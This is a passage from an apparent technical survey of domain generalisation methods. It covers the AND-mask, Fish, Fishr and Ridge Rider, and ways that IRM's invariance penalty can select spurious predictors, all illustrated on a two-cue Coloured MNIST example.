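The IRMv1 penalty uses a single derivative from each environment, but training can also supply a full gradient, with an entry for every weight, and a Hessian, which takes more computation. A cue with a stable link to the label should push the weights in the same direction in every environment, so several methods test for invariance by checking whether gradients or Hessians agree across environments. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) interprets this idea causally and groups the AND-mask, Fish and Fishr under it.

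The methods use different definitions of agreement between environments. The two-cue example can be fitted with a single-layer predictor, $f = w_s s + w_c c$, using half the squared error as the loss. When both weights are zero, the negative gradient for each weight equals that cue's correlation with the label. This is 0.5 for shape in both training environments, but for colour it is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Each cue's gradient therefore has the same sign in both environments, but only shape's has the same size.

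### Minima that exist only in the pooled data

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner of one book drew arrows showing the right moves, and the other book has handwritten solutions. A reader could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and the notes, but this would not help with a third book. Someone who studied only one of the books would not find this combined strategy, whereas learning chess works for either book alone.

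They look for the same difference in the loss surface. Let $\theta^*$ be a minimum of the pooled loss, and let $N_e$ be the connected region around it in which the risk in environment $e$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its value at $\theta^*$. The inconsistency of the minimum is

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{e, e'} \ \max_{\theta \in N_e} \big| R^{e'}(\theta) - R^{e}(\theta) \big|.$$

The score is high if some change to the weights barely changes the loss in one environment but raises it a lot in another. If both environments have zero loss at the minimum and their Hessians are diagonal, the score is roughly $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio between the two environments' curvatures in any direction. For example, if a direction has curvature 0.05 in one environment and 1 in the other, moving along it until the first environment's loss has risen by 0.01 raises the second's by 0.2.

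Ordinary gradient descent follows the arithmetic mean of the two curvatures, 0.525, so it moves quickly in this direction even though the environments disagree. The geometric mean is only 0.22. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore propose combining gradients by a geometric mean, which slows learning wherever the environments disagree. But the geometric mean is undefined when gradients have opposite signs, and a single zero gradient stops all movement. Their practical method compares only the signs of the gradients.

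### The AND-mask

The **AND-mask** compares the signs of the environments' gradients separately for each weight. With $d$ environments and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, weight $j$ receives its usual update only if

$$\Big| \sum_{e} \operatorname{sign}\big(\partial R^e / \partial \theta_j\big) \Big| \ge \tau d.$$

A weight's update is zero unless enough environments agree on the sign of its gradient. With ten environments and $\tau = 0.6$, at least eight must agree. If the gradients were random and the rule required all ten to agree, only one weight in 512 would be updated on average.

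The main test used two interlocking spirals, one for each class, that were the same in all 32 training environments. Each input also had 32 shortcut dimensions. Every environment had its own random vector in these dimensions, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. A straight boundary through the shortcut dimensions could classify all the training data, but the test data had random shortcuts. Of the methods Parascandolo and colleagues tried, which included IRM and standard regularisers such as dropout, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Without the mask, the network needed 1,024 environments before it switched to using the spirals.

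A later comparison on the spirals, with 16 environments, suggests that the size of the AND-mask's advantage over ERM depends on how researchers choose the settings. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) obtained 88.0% with the AND-mask and 45.8% with ERM when they chose settings using the training environments, and 97.3% and 94.2% when they used the test environment.

Parascandolo and colleagues also treated every image as its own environment. They trained a deep image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. The ordinary network memorised the random labels, but the mask prevented this even at a low threshold. With the true labels, both versions learned and generalised. In another run, they randomised 25% of the labels and set the threshold to 0.2, so that at least 60% of the examples in a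 batch had to agree. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels and its test accuracy peaked early, while the masked network's test accuracy kept improving. These results are relevant to the networks that fit Coloured MNIST by memorising exceptions, because the mask blocks updates that only a few images support.

The last experiment used CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. A network learned to imitate an expert player on 64 levels, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 others. Comparing gradients within a batch was slow in standard software, so this version of the mask checked whether gradient signs agreed over successive batches, each from a different level. In the ten best of 1,024 trials, the mask gave a lower test loss than ordinary training.

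### Why sign agreement does not remove colour

The AND-mask works well on the spiral shortcuts because they push a given weight up in some environments and down in others. In the two-cue example, both environments push the colour weight up at first, so the mask blocks colour only once its weight is too large for the first environment but still too small for the second. Starting from zero with very small steps, masked training stops at weights of about 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 for ERM. Colour still determines every prediction, so test accuracy is still 10%.

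Starting from the stable rule, $f = 0.5s$, would not help. Colour's pull there is 0.45 in the first environment and 0.60 in the second, and because the signs agree, the mask allows training to add colour back to the rule. Using colour would improve training accuracy in both environments, but by different amounts, which the mask cannot detect because it compares only signs.

Results on DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods under common rules, are consistent with this. On its version of Coloured MNIST, Shahtalebi and colleagues report scores of 51.3% for the AND-mask and 51.5% for ERM with settings chosen from the training environments, and 58.6% and 57.8% with settings chosen from the test environment.

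Treating each example as an environment makes the two-cue problem harder. At zero weights, 75% of examples pull shape's weight up and 25% pull it down, which gives an average agreement of 0.5. Colour's agreement is 0.7 in the pooled data, so a threshold between the two would tend to block shape and keep colour. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of invariance is stricter than IRM's. They expect every photograph labelled "cow" to contain a cow, and say the method might start to discard the features of cows if some of those photographs didn't. The random label flips in Coloured MNIST break this expectation for shape.

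### The cost of noisy gradients

Noise can make the mask block a useful update even when the right cue is consistent, because a gradient close to zero counts as much as a large one and a small random error can flip its sign. If all $d$ environments must agree and the signs are random, a weight is not updated with probability $1 - 2^{1-d}$, which is 0.5 for two environments and about 0.99997 for sixteen.

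Shahtalebi and colleagues use the term "dead zones" for regions where the mask blocks all movement. On the spirals, the AND-mask's accuracy depended strongly on momentum, a standard technique that keeps weights moving in the direction of earlier updates, which can carry them across a dead zone. Accuracy also varied with the starting weights and fell as the researchers added noise to the spiral coordinates.

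Their replacement, the SAND-mask, multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1:

$$m_j = \max\left(0,\ \tanh\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\Big|\frac{1}{d}\sum_e \operatorname{sign}\big(\partial R^e / \partial \theta_j\big)\Big| - \tau\right)\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the environments' gradients for weight $j$ divided by the square of their mean. Updates become smaller when the gradients differ in size. But for colour, when the weights are zero, $\sigma_j^2$ is only about 0.02, and with $\tau = 0.9$ the multiplier is above 0.99. The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is too small for this rule to slow the learning of colour at the start.

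The SAND-mask scored 62.3% on DomainBed's Coloured MNIST with settings chosen using the test environment, 3.7 points more than the AND-mask. On the spirals, with settings chosen using the training environments, it scored only 49.2%, against 88.0% for the AND-mask. Shahtalebi and colleagues also point out that masks in general add nothing to the loss, so training keeps reducing the training loss after it has found an invariant solution and can move away from that solution.

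### Matching average gradients with Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, add a reward for agreement to the objective instead of blocking updates. For two environments with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, they minimise

$$\bar{R}(\theta) - \gamma\, g_1 \cdot g_2,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average risk and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the reward. If the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive, a small step that lowers the risk in one environment also lowers it in the other.

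Optimising this directly requires second derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them by copying the weights and taking one small step on a batch from each environment in random order. It then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. With step size $\alpha$ and the first environment first, the copy ends at approximately

$$\theta - \alpha (g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2\, g_1,$$

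where $H_2$ is the second environment's Hessian. The last term appears because the second gradient is computed after the first step. Averaged over both orders, it becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 (H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2)$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$ times the gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$. Fish therefore increases the inner product using first derivatives only. In the researchers' tests, it was about ten times as fast as optimising the objective directly.

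The data set used to test Fish contains coloured squares and ovals. Each environment has its own two colours, one for each shape, and the test set assigns the training colours to shapes at random. With at least ten environments, Fish exceeded 90% test accuracy, while ERM stayed near chance up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish depended on the division into environments. With ten environments, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the researchers formed batches at random instead of by environment.

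A colour in that data set predicts the label in only one environment, so learning it does not help in the others, whereas colour in the two-cue example helps in both. The gradient inner product at zero weights is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.73$, and colour contributes 0.48 of it. The objective above has a minimum if $\gamma$ is below about 0.37, and colour has the larger weight at every minimum. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the weights are 0.30 on shape and 0.60 on colour, almost the same as for ERM. On DomainBed's Coloured MNIST, Fish scored 51.6% and ERM 52.0%, with settings chosen using the training environments.

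Shi and colleagues had more success on some real data. On tissue images from five hospitals, Fish reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for ERM. On camera-trap images from 324 locations, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) was 22.0, below ERM's 31.0. They suspect the large number of environments caused the lower score.

### Matching gradient variances with Fishr

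An average gradient hides disagreement between the examples within an environment. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute a gradient for each example and take the variance of these gradients for every weight. Writing $v_e$ for the list of variances in environment $e$ and $\bar{v}$ for its mean over the $d$ environments, they add the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{d} \sum_{e} \lVert v_e - \bar{v} \rVert^2.$$

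The **Fisher information matrix** connects gradients to curvature. It averages the products of per-example gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and for cross-entropy it approximates the Hessian. Computing it requires a separate gradient calculation for every class, so researchers often use the actual labels instead. The diagonal of the resulting matrix contains the average squared gradients, which equal the gradient variances when the average gradient is zero. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that using the actual labels is not fully justified, since it requires the predictions to be close to the true label probabilities.

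The approximation held well on Coloured MNIST. For a network trained with ERM, the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian had a cosine similarity (1 means exactly proportional) of 0.996 or more in both environments. Training with Fishr reduced the squared difference between the environments' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027, and the squared difference between their risks from 0.01 to 0.0000038.

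In the two-cue example, if the loss is half the squared error, an example's gradient is $(f - y)s$ for shape's weight and $(f - y)c$ for colour's. Since $s$ and $c$ are $\pm 1$, the average square of either gradient is the environment's mean squared error. A version of Fishr that matches these average squares, which Ramé and colleagues found to perform similarly, therefore penalises the same quantity as V-REx here, the variation in risk across environments.

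Like V-REx, Fishr has difficulty when the amount of noise differs between environments. In the regression with a cause and an effect, the correct, stable rule has different gradient variances in the different environments, so the penalty would push training away from it.

For Coloured MNIST, Ramé and colleagues replaced the penalty in the IRM code with Fishr's and kept the settings tuned for IRM, including a late jump in the penalty weight. Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 65.6% for IRM and 67.2% for V-REx. On DomainBed's version, with settings chosen using the test environment, Fishr scored 68.8% and ERM 57.8%. Comparing the sizes of gradients as well as their signs thus seems to help when colour predicts the label in the same direction in every training environment. Fishr also adds little training time if the variances are computed only for the final classifier. On the PACS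 images, the increase was 2.7%.

### Matching exact Hessians

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares the Hessians themselves. In 2023, Hemati and colleagues introduced methods that matched both gradients and Hessians, but estimated the Hessians by repeated gradient calculations or random sampling. Chen and colleagues restrict the comparison to the final classifier, whose Hessian has an exact formula.

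They also give a bound on how much worse a classifier can do in a new environment. Suppose one classifier is optimal in every training environment. For classifiers whose squared distance from it is at most $\delta$, the loss above the best possible can be larger in the new environment than in training by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, \max_{i \ne j} \lVert H_i - H_j \rVert_F,$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $\delta$. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The bound also assumes that each training loss is strongly convex in the classifier's weights and that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. Any mixture of the two Coloured MNIST training environments has a colour correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, so the bound does not apply to the test environment, where it is −0.8.

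The two-cue example shows why gradients have to match as well. If the representation keeps only colour and the loss is half the squared error, the classifier has one weight and its curvature is 1 in both environments, so the Hessians match. The gradients differ because the best weight is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. Colour's curvature does differ between the environments in a two-layer network near zero weights, where Ridge Rider starts.

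### How Ridge Rider searches

Ridge Rider, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, looks for solutions that gradient descent would miss. Gradient descent from a saddle turns towards the most negative curvature, so restarting it many times tends to produce the same kind of solution. Ridge Rider forces separate copies of the network to follow different eigenvectors, which the researchers call ridges:

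1. Start at or near a saddle, for example by setting the weights close to zero.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the Hessian with negative eigenvalues, and make a copy of the network for each one to be explored. Each eigenvector can be followed in two opposite directions.
3. Move a copy a small distance along its eigenvector, recompute the Hessian and continue along the new eigenvector closest to the old one.
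4. Stop when a chosen condition fails, for instance when the curvature is no longer negative or the loss stops falling. Then branch again from that point.
5. Where no negative curvature remains, finish with gradient descent if necessary.

The list of eigenvectors followed at each branching point identifies a solution. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls throughout a ride as long as the curvature stays negative and successive eigenvectors point in broadly similar directions.

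After training, the user picks one of the solutions with validation data. The researchers argue that this is safer than optimising validation performance directly, because choosing from a finite set of candidates limits overfitting. For Coloured MNIST, though, choosing with validation data from the training environments would favour solutions that use colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time there. The user would need data from another environment or a different way to choose.

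In a small reinforcement-learning problem, where an agent chose left or right at each branch of a tree, Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the rewarding solutions, while gradient descent found at most 50%. On ordinary MNIST, Ridge Rider trained a network with 128 hidden units to about 98% accuracy. The first ridge it followed determined the order in which the network learned the digits. Ridges with very negative curvature led the network to learn 0 and 1 first, while some with weaker curvature led it to learn 8 first. When the researchers kept following the original eigenvector without updating it, accuracy never exceeded 90%.

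### Requiring the same curvature in every environment

The extension to OOD data comes from a coordination problem. Two players must independently learn the same features from different training environments. They may agree on a method and starting weights beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards. A direction is a safe choice only if both players would find it. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore require a direction $v$ to satisfy

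$$H_e\, v = \kappa\, v \quad \text{for every training environment } e, \qquad \kappa < 0,$$

with the same curvature $\kappa$ throughout.

The table applies this condition to the two-layer network in the two-cue example. At the saddle, a cue's negative curvature is minus its correlation with the label. The last row shows colour's curvature after the network has learned the best shape-only rule.

| Direction | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
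|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, at the start | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Colour, at the start | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Colour, after learning shape | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.525 |

The colour and shape directions are eigenvectors with negative curvature in each environment, so both would pass a test that compared only direction or sign. Requiring the curvature to be equal across environments rules out colour and selects shape, the slower cue, which gradient descent would learn second.

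The condition also stops the multi-environment version of Ridge Rider at the shape rule. The shape rule is a saddle of the pooled loss, because adding colour would still lower the loss. The basic version would branch there, follow colour and reach the ERM predictor, which is the only minimum in this example. The multi-environment version has no consistent direction left to follow, because colour's two curvatures still differ in the last row.

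The curvature at the saddle is the negative of the average product of the cue and the label, so it also depends on how widely the cue varies. Equal curvature is therefore not the same as an invariant link to the label. In the regression with a cause and an effect, the curvatures in the two environments are −10 and −20 for $X_1$, and −20 and −40 for $X_2$. $X_1$ fails the equal-curvature condition even though its correct weight is 1 in both environments, and no linear combination of the two inputs passes either. Shape passes in the two-cue example partly because its variance is always 1.

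### Ridge Rider on Coloured MNIST

Raw pixels usually offer no direction that meets the condition, so the network has to learn features that create one. Parker-Holder and colleagues split the weights into an early part, which extracts features, and a later part, in which they follow a ridge. They train the early part and a candidate direction $v$ together. The training loss favours directions that are close to an eigenvector in both environments and have negative curvature. It also penalises the disagreement

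$$\frac{|v^\top (H_1 - H_2)\, v|}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for shape and 0.2 for colour at the start of the two-cue example. A further term makes the two Hessians similar along random directions. The program then takes one step along $v$, updates the features and $v$ again, and repeats.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.8% |
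| IRM | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

Ridge Rider's accuracies are averages over 30 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for test accuracy is about ±2.4 points. A network that relied mainly on colour would score far below 50% at test, so curvature agreement steered training towards shape. But IRM was 7.3 points more accurate at test with a much simpler penalty. The Ridge Rider figures come from the ninth step along the ridge, where accuracy peaked, so the result also depends on stopping at the right step. The researchers resampled the starting network whenever the initial search for features failed to reach a low loss.

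The experiment used two training environments, and the loss for finding a common direction is written for exactly two. The experiment does not show how the method would behave with many environments or with large image classifiers. The number of entries in a Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, so even the small network for ordinary MNIST, with about 100,000 weights, has a Hessian with about ten billion entries. Ridge Rider avoids storing the matrix by computing only its product with a chosen vector, but it must do this many times to find an eigenvector and keep following it.

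Parker-Holder and colleagues say that harder problems will require better ways to handle noise and to find eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are far from the extremes. Slow cues are particularly hard to find because their curvature is less negative than that of the cues learned first. In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022) say that finding all the eigenvectors often takes too much computation to be practical. They give a more efficient way to estimate those with negative eigenvalues, and extend the branching search to problems in which several agents each minimise their own loss. They aim for a more varied set of solutions and do not test whether a direction is consistent across environments.

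## When an invariance penalty selects the wrong predictor

In the two-cue example, where shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight selects the right predictor, which is half the value of shape. If shape disagrees with the label only 10% of the time, the same objective selects a predictor that also uses colour, and a larger penalty weight can make that predictor use colour more.

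### A mixed predictor with zero penalty

Write $a$ for shape's correlation with the label and $b_e$ for colour's correlation in environment $e$. For the predictor $f = w_s s + w_c c$ and half the squared error, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

$$w_s^2 + w_c^2 + 2ab_e\, w_s w_c = a\, w_s + b_e\, w_c.$$

Kamath and colleagues first solved these equations numerically. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them a solution by hand. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves

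$$2a\, w_s w_c = w_c.$$

One possibility is $w_c = 0$, which gives the zero rule and the shape rule $w_s = a$. The other is

$$w_s = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_c = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

This second pair exists only when $a^2 > \tfrac12$, that is, when shape disagrees with the label in fewer than about 14.6% of cases. At the original 25%, the number under the square root is −0.5, so the problem does not arise. At 10%, $a$ is 0.8 and the weights are 0.625 on shape and 0.33 on colour.

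Kamath and colleagues set colour to disagree with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table lists the risks.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Risk, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
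| Mixed | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

The mixed predictor has zero penalty and a lower training risk than shape alone, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty weight is unlimited. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the predictor's weight on colour grows from 0.25 to 0.33. The paper reports a test risk of 0.28 for ERM, but the ERM predictor it gives has a test risk of 0.30.

The penalty is zero because two errors cancel. When both cues are $+1$, the mixed predictor outputs 0.956, but the expected label is only 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, it outputs 0.294, but the expected labels are 0.385 and 0.5. Shrinking all the outputs would reduce the first error and increase the second by the same amount. The predictor violates IRM's original constraint, because an unrestricted classifier could adjust the two outputs separately.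 Kamath and colleagues prove that only the predictor that uses shape alone and the zero rule satisfy that constraint here.

Adding environments with the same shape reliability does not rule out the mixed predictor. The derivative is a linear function of colour's disagreement rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate. More environments can still change which predictor has the lower training risk, because the mixed predictor has the lower risk only while colour's average disagreement rate is below about 29%. A third training environment with a rate of 45% would raise the average to 30%, and IRMv1 would then select the shape predictor.

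The harm is also narrower than the test risk suggests, because only the mixed predictor's confidence suffers. With squared loss, it gives shape more weight than colour whenever shape is imperfect, so it predicts the same labels as shape alone and is 90% accurate at test. The mixed predictor is also not always worse than ERM. With the original colour rates of 20% and 10%, it stays the same, but ERM relies more on colour and has a test risk of 0.42.

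Cross-entropy allows a similar predictor when shape disagrees with the label in fewer than about 7.7% of cases. In tests with neural networks and squared loss, Kamath and colleagues found a milder failure than the theory predicts. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Coloured MNIST, but the two had about the same test loss in the 10% setting. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, especially if colour was the stable cue.

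### Several stable cues, and finite data

Even the original constraint can select a poor predictor when more than one cue is stable. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two cues, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. Given either cue alone, the expected label is 0.3 times that cue in every environment. The first cue is 0 a third of the time in every environment. The second is rarely 0 in training, so it is the better predictor there, but it is almost always 0 in some later environments. IRM selects the second cue, and its worst-case risk is 0.5, no better than always predicting 0. Using the first cue would give a risk of 0.47 in every environment.

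Exact invariance is also too strict for finite data. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They imitated sampling error by changing shape's rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and colour's by similar amounts. With these rates, requiring a zero derivative in all three environments selects the zero rule. IRMv1 behaved much as before at small penalty weights but jumped to the zero rule at larger weights. A penalty weight can therefore be too large for the amount of data.

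### Fewer environments than spurious dimensions

The two-cue example has two environments and only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies the case of many spurious features. In its model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the stable and spurious features follow Gaussian distributions whose means change sign with the label. The stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the means and variances of the $d_e$ spurious features differ. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments and observes a mixture of all the features, from which they can be recovered.

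If the mixture is linear, the best predictor based on stable features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if

$$E > d_e,$$

apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments, and spurious means that are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training risk. Each new environment removes one dimension of such features.

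An invariance penalty can select the wrong predictor when changes in two spurious features cancel out. Suppose each feature has variance 1. The first has mean $0.6y$ in one environment and $0.8y$ in the other, and the second has means $0.8y$ and $0.6y$. Their sum has mean $1.4y$ in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both, and it is right about 84% of the time. If the stable feature is right only 75% of the time, a predictor that uses only the spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and is more accurate in training than the stable feature. In a new environment where both means are $-0.7y$, that predictor is right 16% of the time. A third training environment with means of $0.5y$ and $0.5y$ would have shown that the sum is also unstable.

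Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in general that such purely spurious predictors exist when there are too few environments and the spurious features predict the label well enough. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues gave a sufficient number of environments but did not show what happens with fewer. The new result covers that case and extends to V-REx and similar objectives.

### A predictor that changes outside the training data

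For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. In many dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre. They draw a ball around each centre of the spurious features in training, large enough to hold almost all the points. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls, but outside them it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier uses both.

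If all spurious features have variance 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ with $\epsilon > 1$, the share of training points outside them is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so no realistic data set would contain such a point. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. But if a new environment's centre is far enough from all the training centres, nearly all its points fall outside the balls, and the predictor matches ERM on them. If the link between the spurious features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of them. This error rate assumes that ERM's classifier predicts reasonably well in each training environment.

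Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only when the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would do well too. A defender of IRM can reply that the nonlinear theorem proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. The proof gives no reason for a network to learn to switch its features off inside the balls and on outside them. The linear theorem is harder to dismiss, because it describes the optimum. But the failure it describes requires at least as many spurious dimensions as training environments, and a real problem may have few that matter. Coloured MNIST has one spurious dimension and two training environments.

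Other methods may also need fewer environments than IRM. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, point to two later algorithms that first project the data to fewer dimensions and then fit a classifier. One of them, co-authored by Rosenfeld, aims for guarantees with a logarithmic number of environments. The guarantees for both algorithms assume unlimited data.

### How much data IRM needs compared with ERM

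*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest theoretical defence of IRM, comparing it with ERM under two kinds of change between environments. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and both methods converge to the right predictor with similar amounts of data. In the second kind, a spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, and ERM keeps using that feature even with unlimited data.

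For linear problems of the second kind, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, IRM's squared distance from the stable weights is at most $\epsilon$ if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16 L'^4}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L'$ bounds the derivative in the penalty and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate predictors. Because the bound depends on the squared distance, halving the guaranteed distance takes 16 times as many examples. The result also needs diverse environments. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the stable features, the required number of environments grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

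The guarantee assumes that the label equals a function of the stable features plus independent noise. Random flips of a binary label violate this assumption, so the guarantee does not contradict the mixed predictor of Kamath and colleagues.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on versions of Coloured MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When colour depended on the label, as in the original, IRM outperformed ERM regardless of the amount of data. When colour was linked to the digit only through how images were selected, neither method was clearly better. In a third version, colour depended on whether the label had been flipped, so a network could use colour to correct a prediction based on shape. ERM's test error was about 70% and IRM's was about 45%, not much better than guessing.

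### Cues that reveal the environment

The invariance condition compares expected labels only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. A representation whose values never overlap between environments therefore satisfies the condition trivially. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a data set, Coloured MNIST Plus, that encourages models to exploit this loophole.

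In the first training environment, 90% of the digits have label 1, compared with 10% in the second. Digits with label 1 are usually green in the first environment and blue in the second, while those with label 0 are usually red in both. The parameter $\rho$ sets how often a digit has its usual colour. Predicting the label from shape is still correct at most 75% of the time.

Suppose a network could identify the environment perfectly. With labels written as $\pm 1$, it could output 0.8 for every image in the first environment and −0.8 for every image in the second. These outputs equal the average label in each environment, so rescaling them would not lower the squared loss, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The risk is 0.18 in each environment, compared with 0.375 for the best rule based on shape, so IRMv1 selects this predictor even though its output does not depend on the digit.

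This problem is hard to see in the original Coloured MNIST because its environments are so alike. In the two-cue example, both environments have equal numbers of each colour, so colour alone can't be used to tell them apart. Shape and colour agree in 65% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, so even the two together give only weak evidence of which environment an image came from.

To close the loophole, Guo and colleagues add a second penalty that makes the distribution of features for each label similar across environments. They train a second network, the discriminator, to predict the environment from the features and the label, and they train the main network to produce features that make this prediction inaccurate. The table gives test accuracy for settings chosen without access to the test environment.

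| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Feature matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with feature matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination helped considerably at the two lower settings but not at 0.9, where it performed at chance. Balancing the two labels within each environment did not fix IRM either. Still, IRM was far better than ERM throughout, so the loophole weakened the penalty but did not make it useless.

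### Networks that fit every training example

Yoshida and Slavakis pointed out that the penalty is almost zero for a large network that memorises its training images, whichever cue it uses. With cross-entropy, for example, the squared derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ if every output has size 10 and the correct sign.

Wald and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, IRMv1 with cross-entropy and vanishing weight decay converges to the max-margin classifier when the training data are linearly separable. ERM converges to the same classifier, so the invariance penalty has no effect on the boundary in this limit.

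Their main theorem covers every learning rule that **interpolates**, meaning that it fits all the training examples. Inputs in environment $e$ follow

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\mu_c + y\theta_e\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the direction of the stable signal, $\mu_s$ is the perpendicular direction of the spurious signal, and $\theta_e$ sets the spurious signal's strength and sign. The learner has two environments, with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2$ not too negative. A rule's robust error is its highest error rate for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1. For any two sample sizes above 65, any target error and any sufficiently small positive margin, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

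1. A method that does not interpolate achieves a robust error below the target.
2. A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data.
3. Every learning rule that separates the training data with at least the given margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement assumes that the two signal directions are random. The classifier $\mu_c$ is invariant and separates the data, but no algorithm can reliably pick it out from the many other classifiers that separate the data.

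In so many dimensions, a learned classifier is effectively a weighted sum of the training inputs. To classify an example correctly by a margin, it has to use some of that example's own noise, which requires giving the example weight. But every example from the first environment also carries the spurious signal. If $\theta_2 = 0$, an invariant classifier needs the weights of the first environment's examples to sum to zero, but fitting all those examples makes the sum positive.

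The theorem shows that such settings exist, not that every large network is in one. It applies to linear classifiers trained on data with far more dimensions than examples, usually with a spurious signal stronger than the stable one. It does not cover the IRM network that succeeded on Coloured MNIST, whose training accuracy was only 70.8%.

The method in the first statement splits the data in half. It uses one half to fit a separate classifier for each environment, and the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers' outputs, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage chooses only two numbers, so it cannot memorise its examples.

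Wald and colleagues simulated the problem with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had much lower robust error than ERM. Beyond a few hundred dimensions, all five fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached ERM's. IRMv1's was almost the same as ERM's. The two-stage method remained robust.

The next experiment used linear classifiers trained on Waterbirds, with random features computed from a pre-trained image network. A penalty on the difference in missed detections between land and water backgrounds stopped working once there were about 1,000 features, enough to fit every training image. In the two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

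### When the search itself is hard

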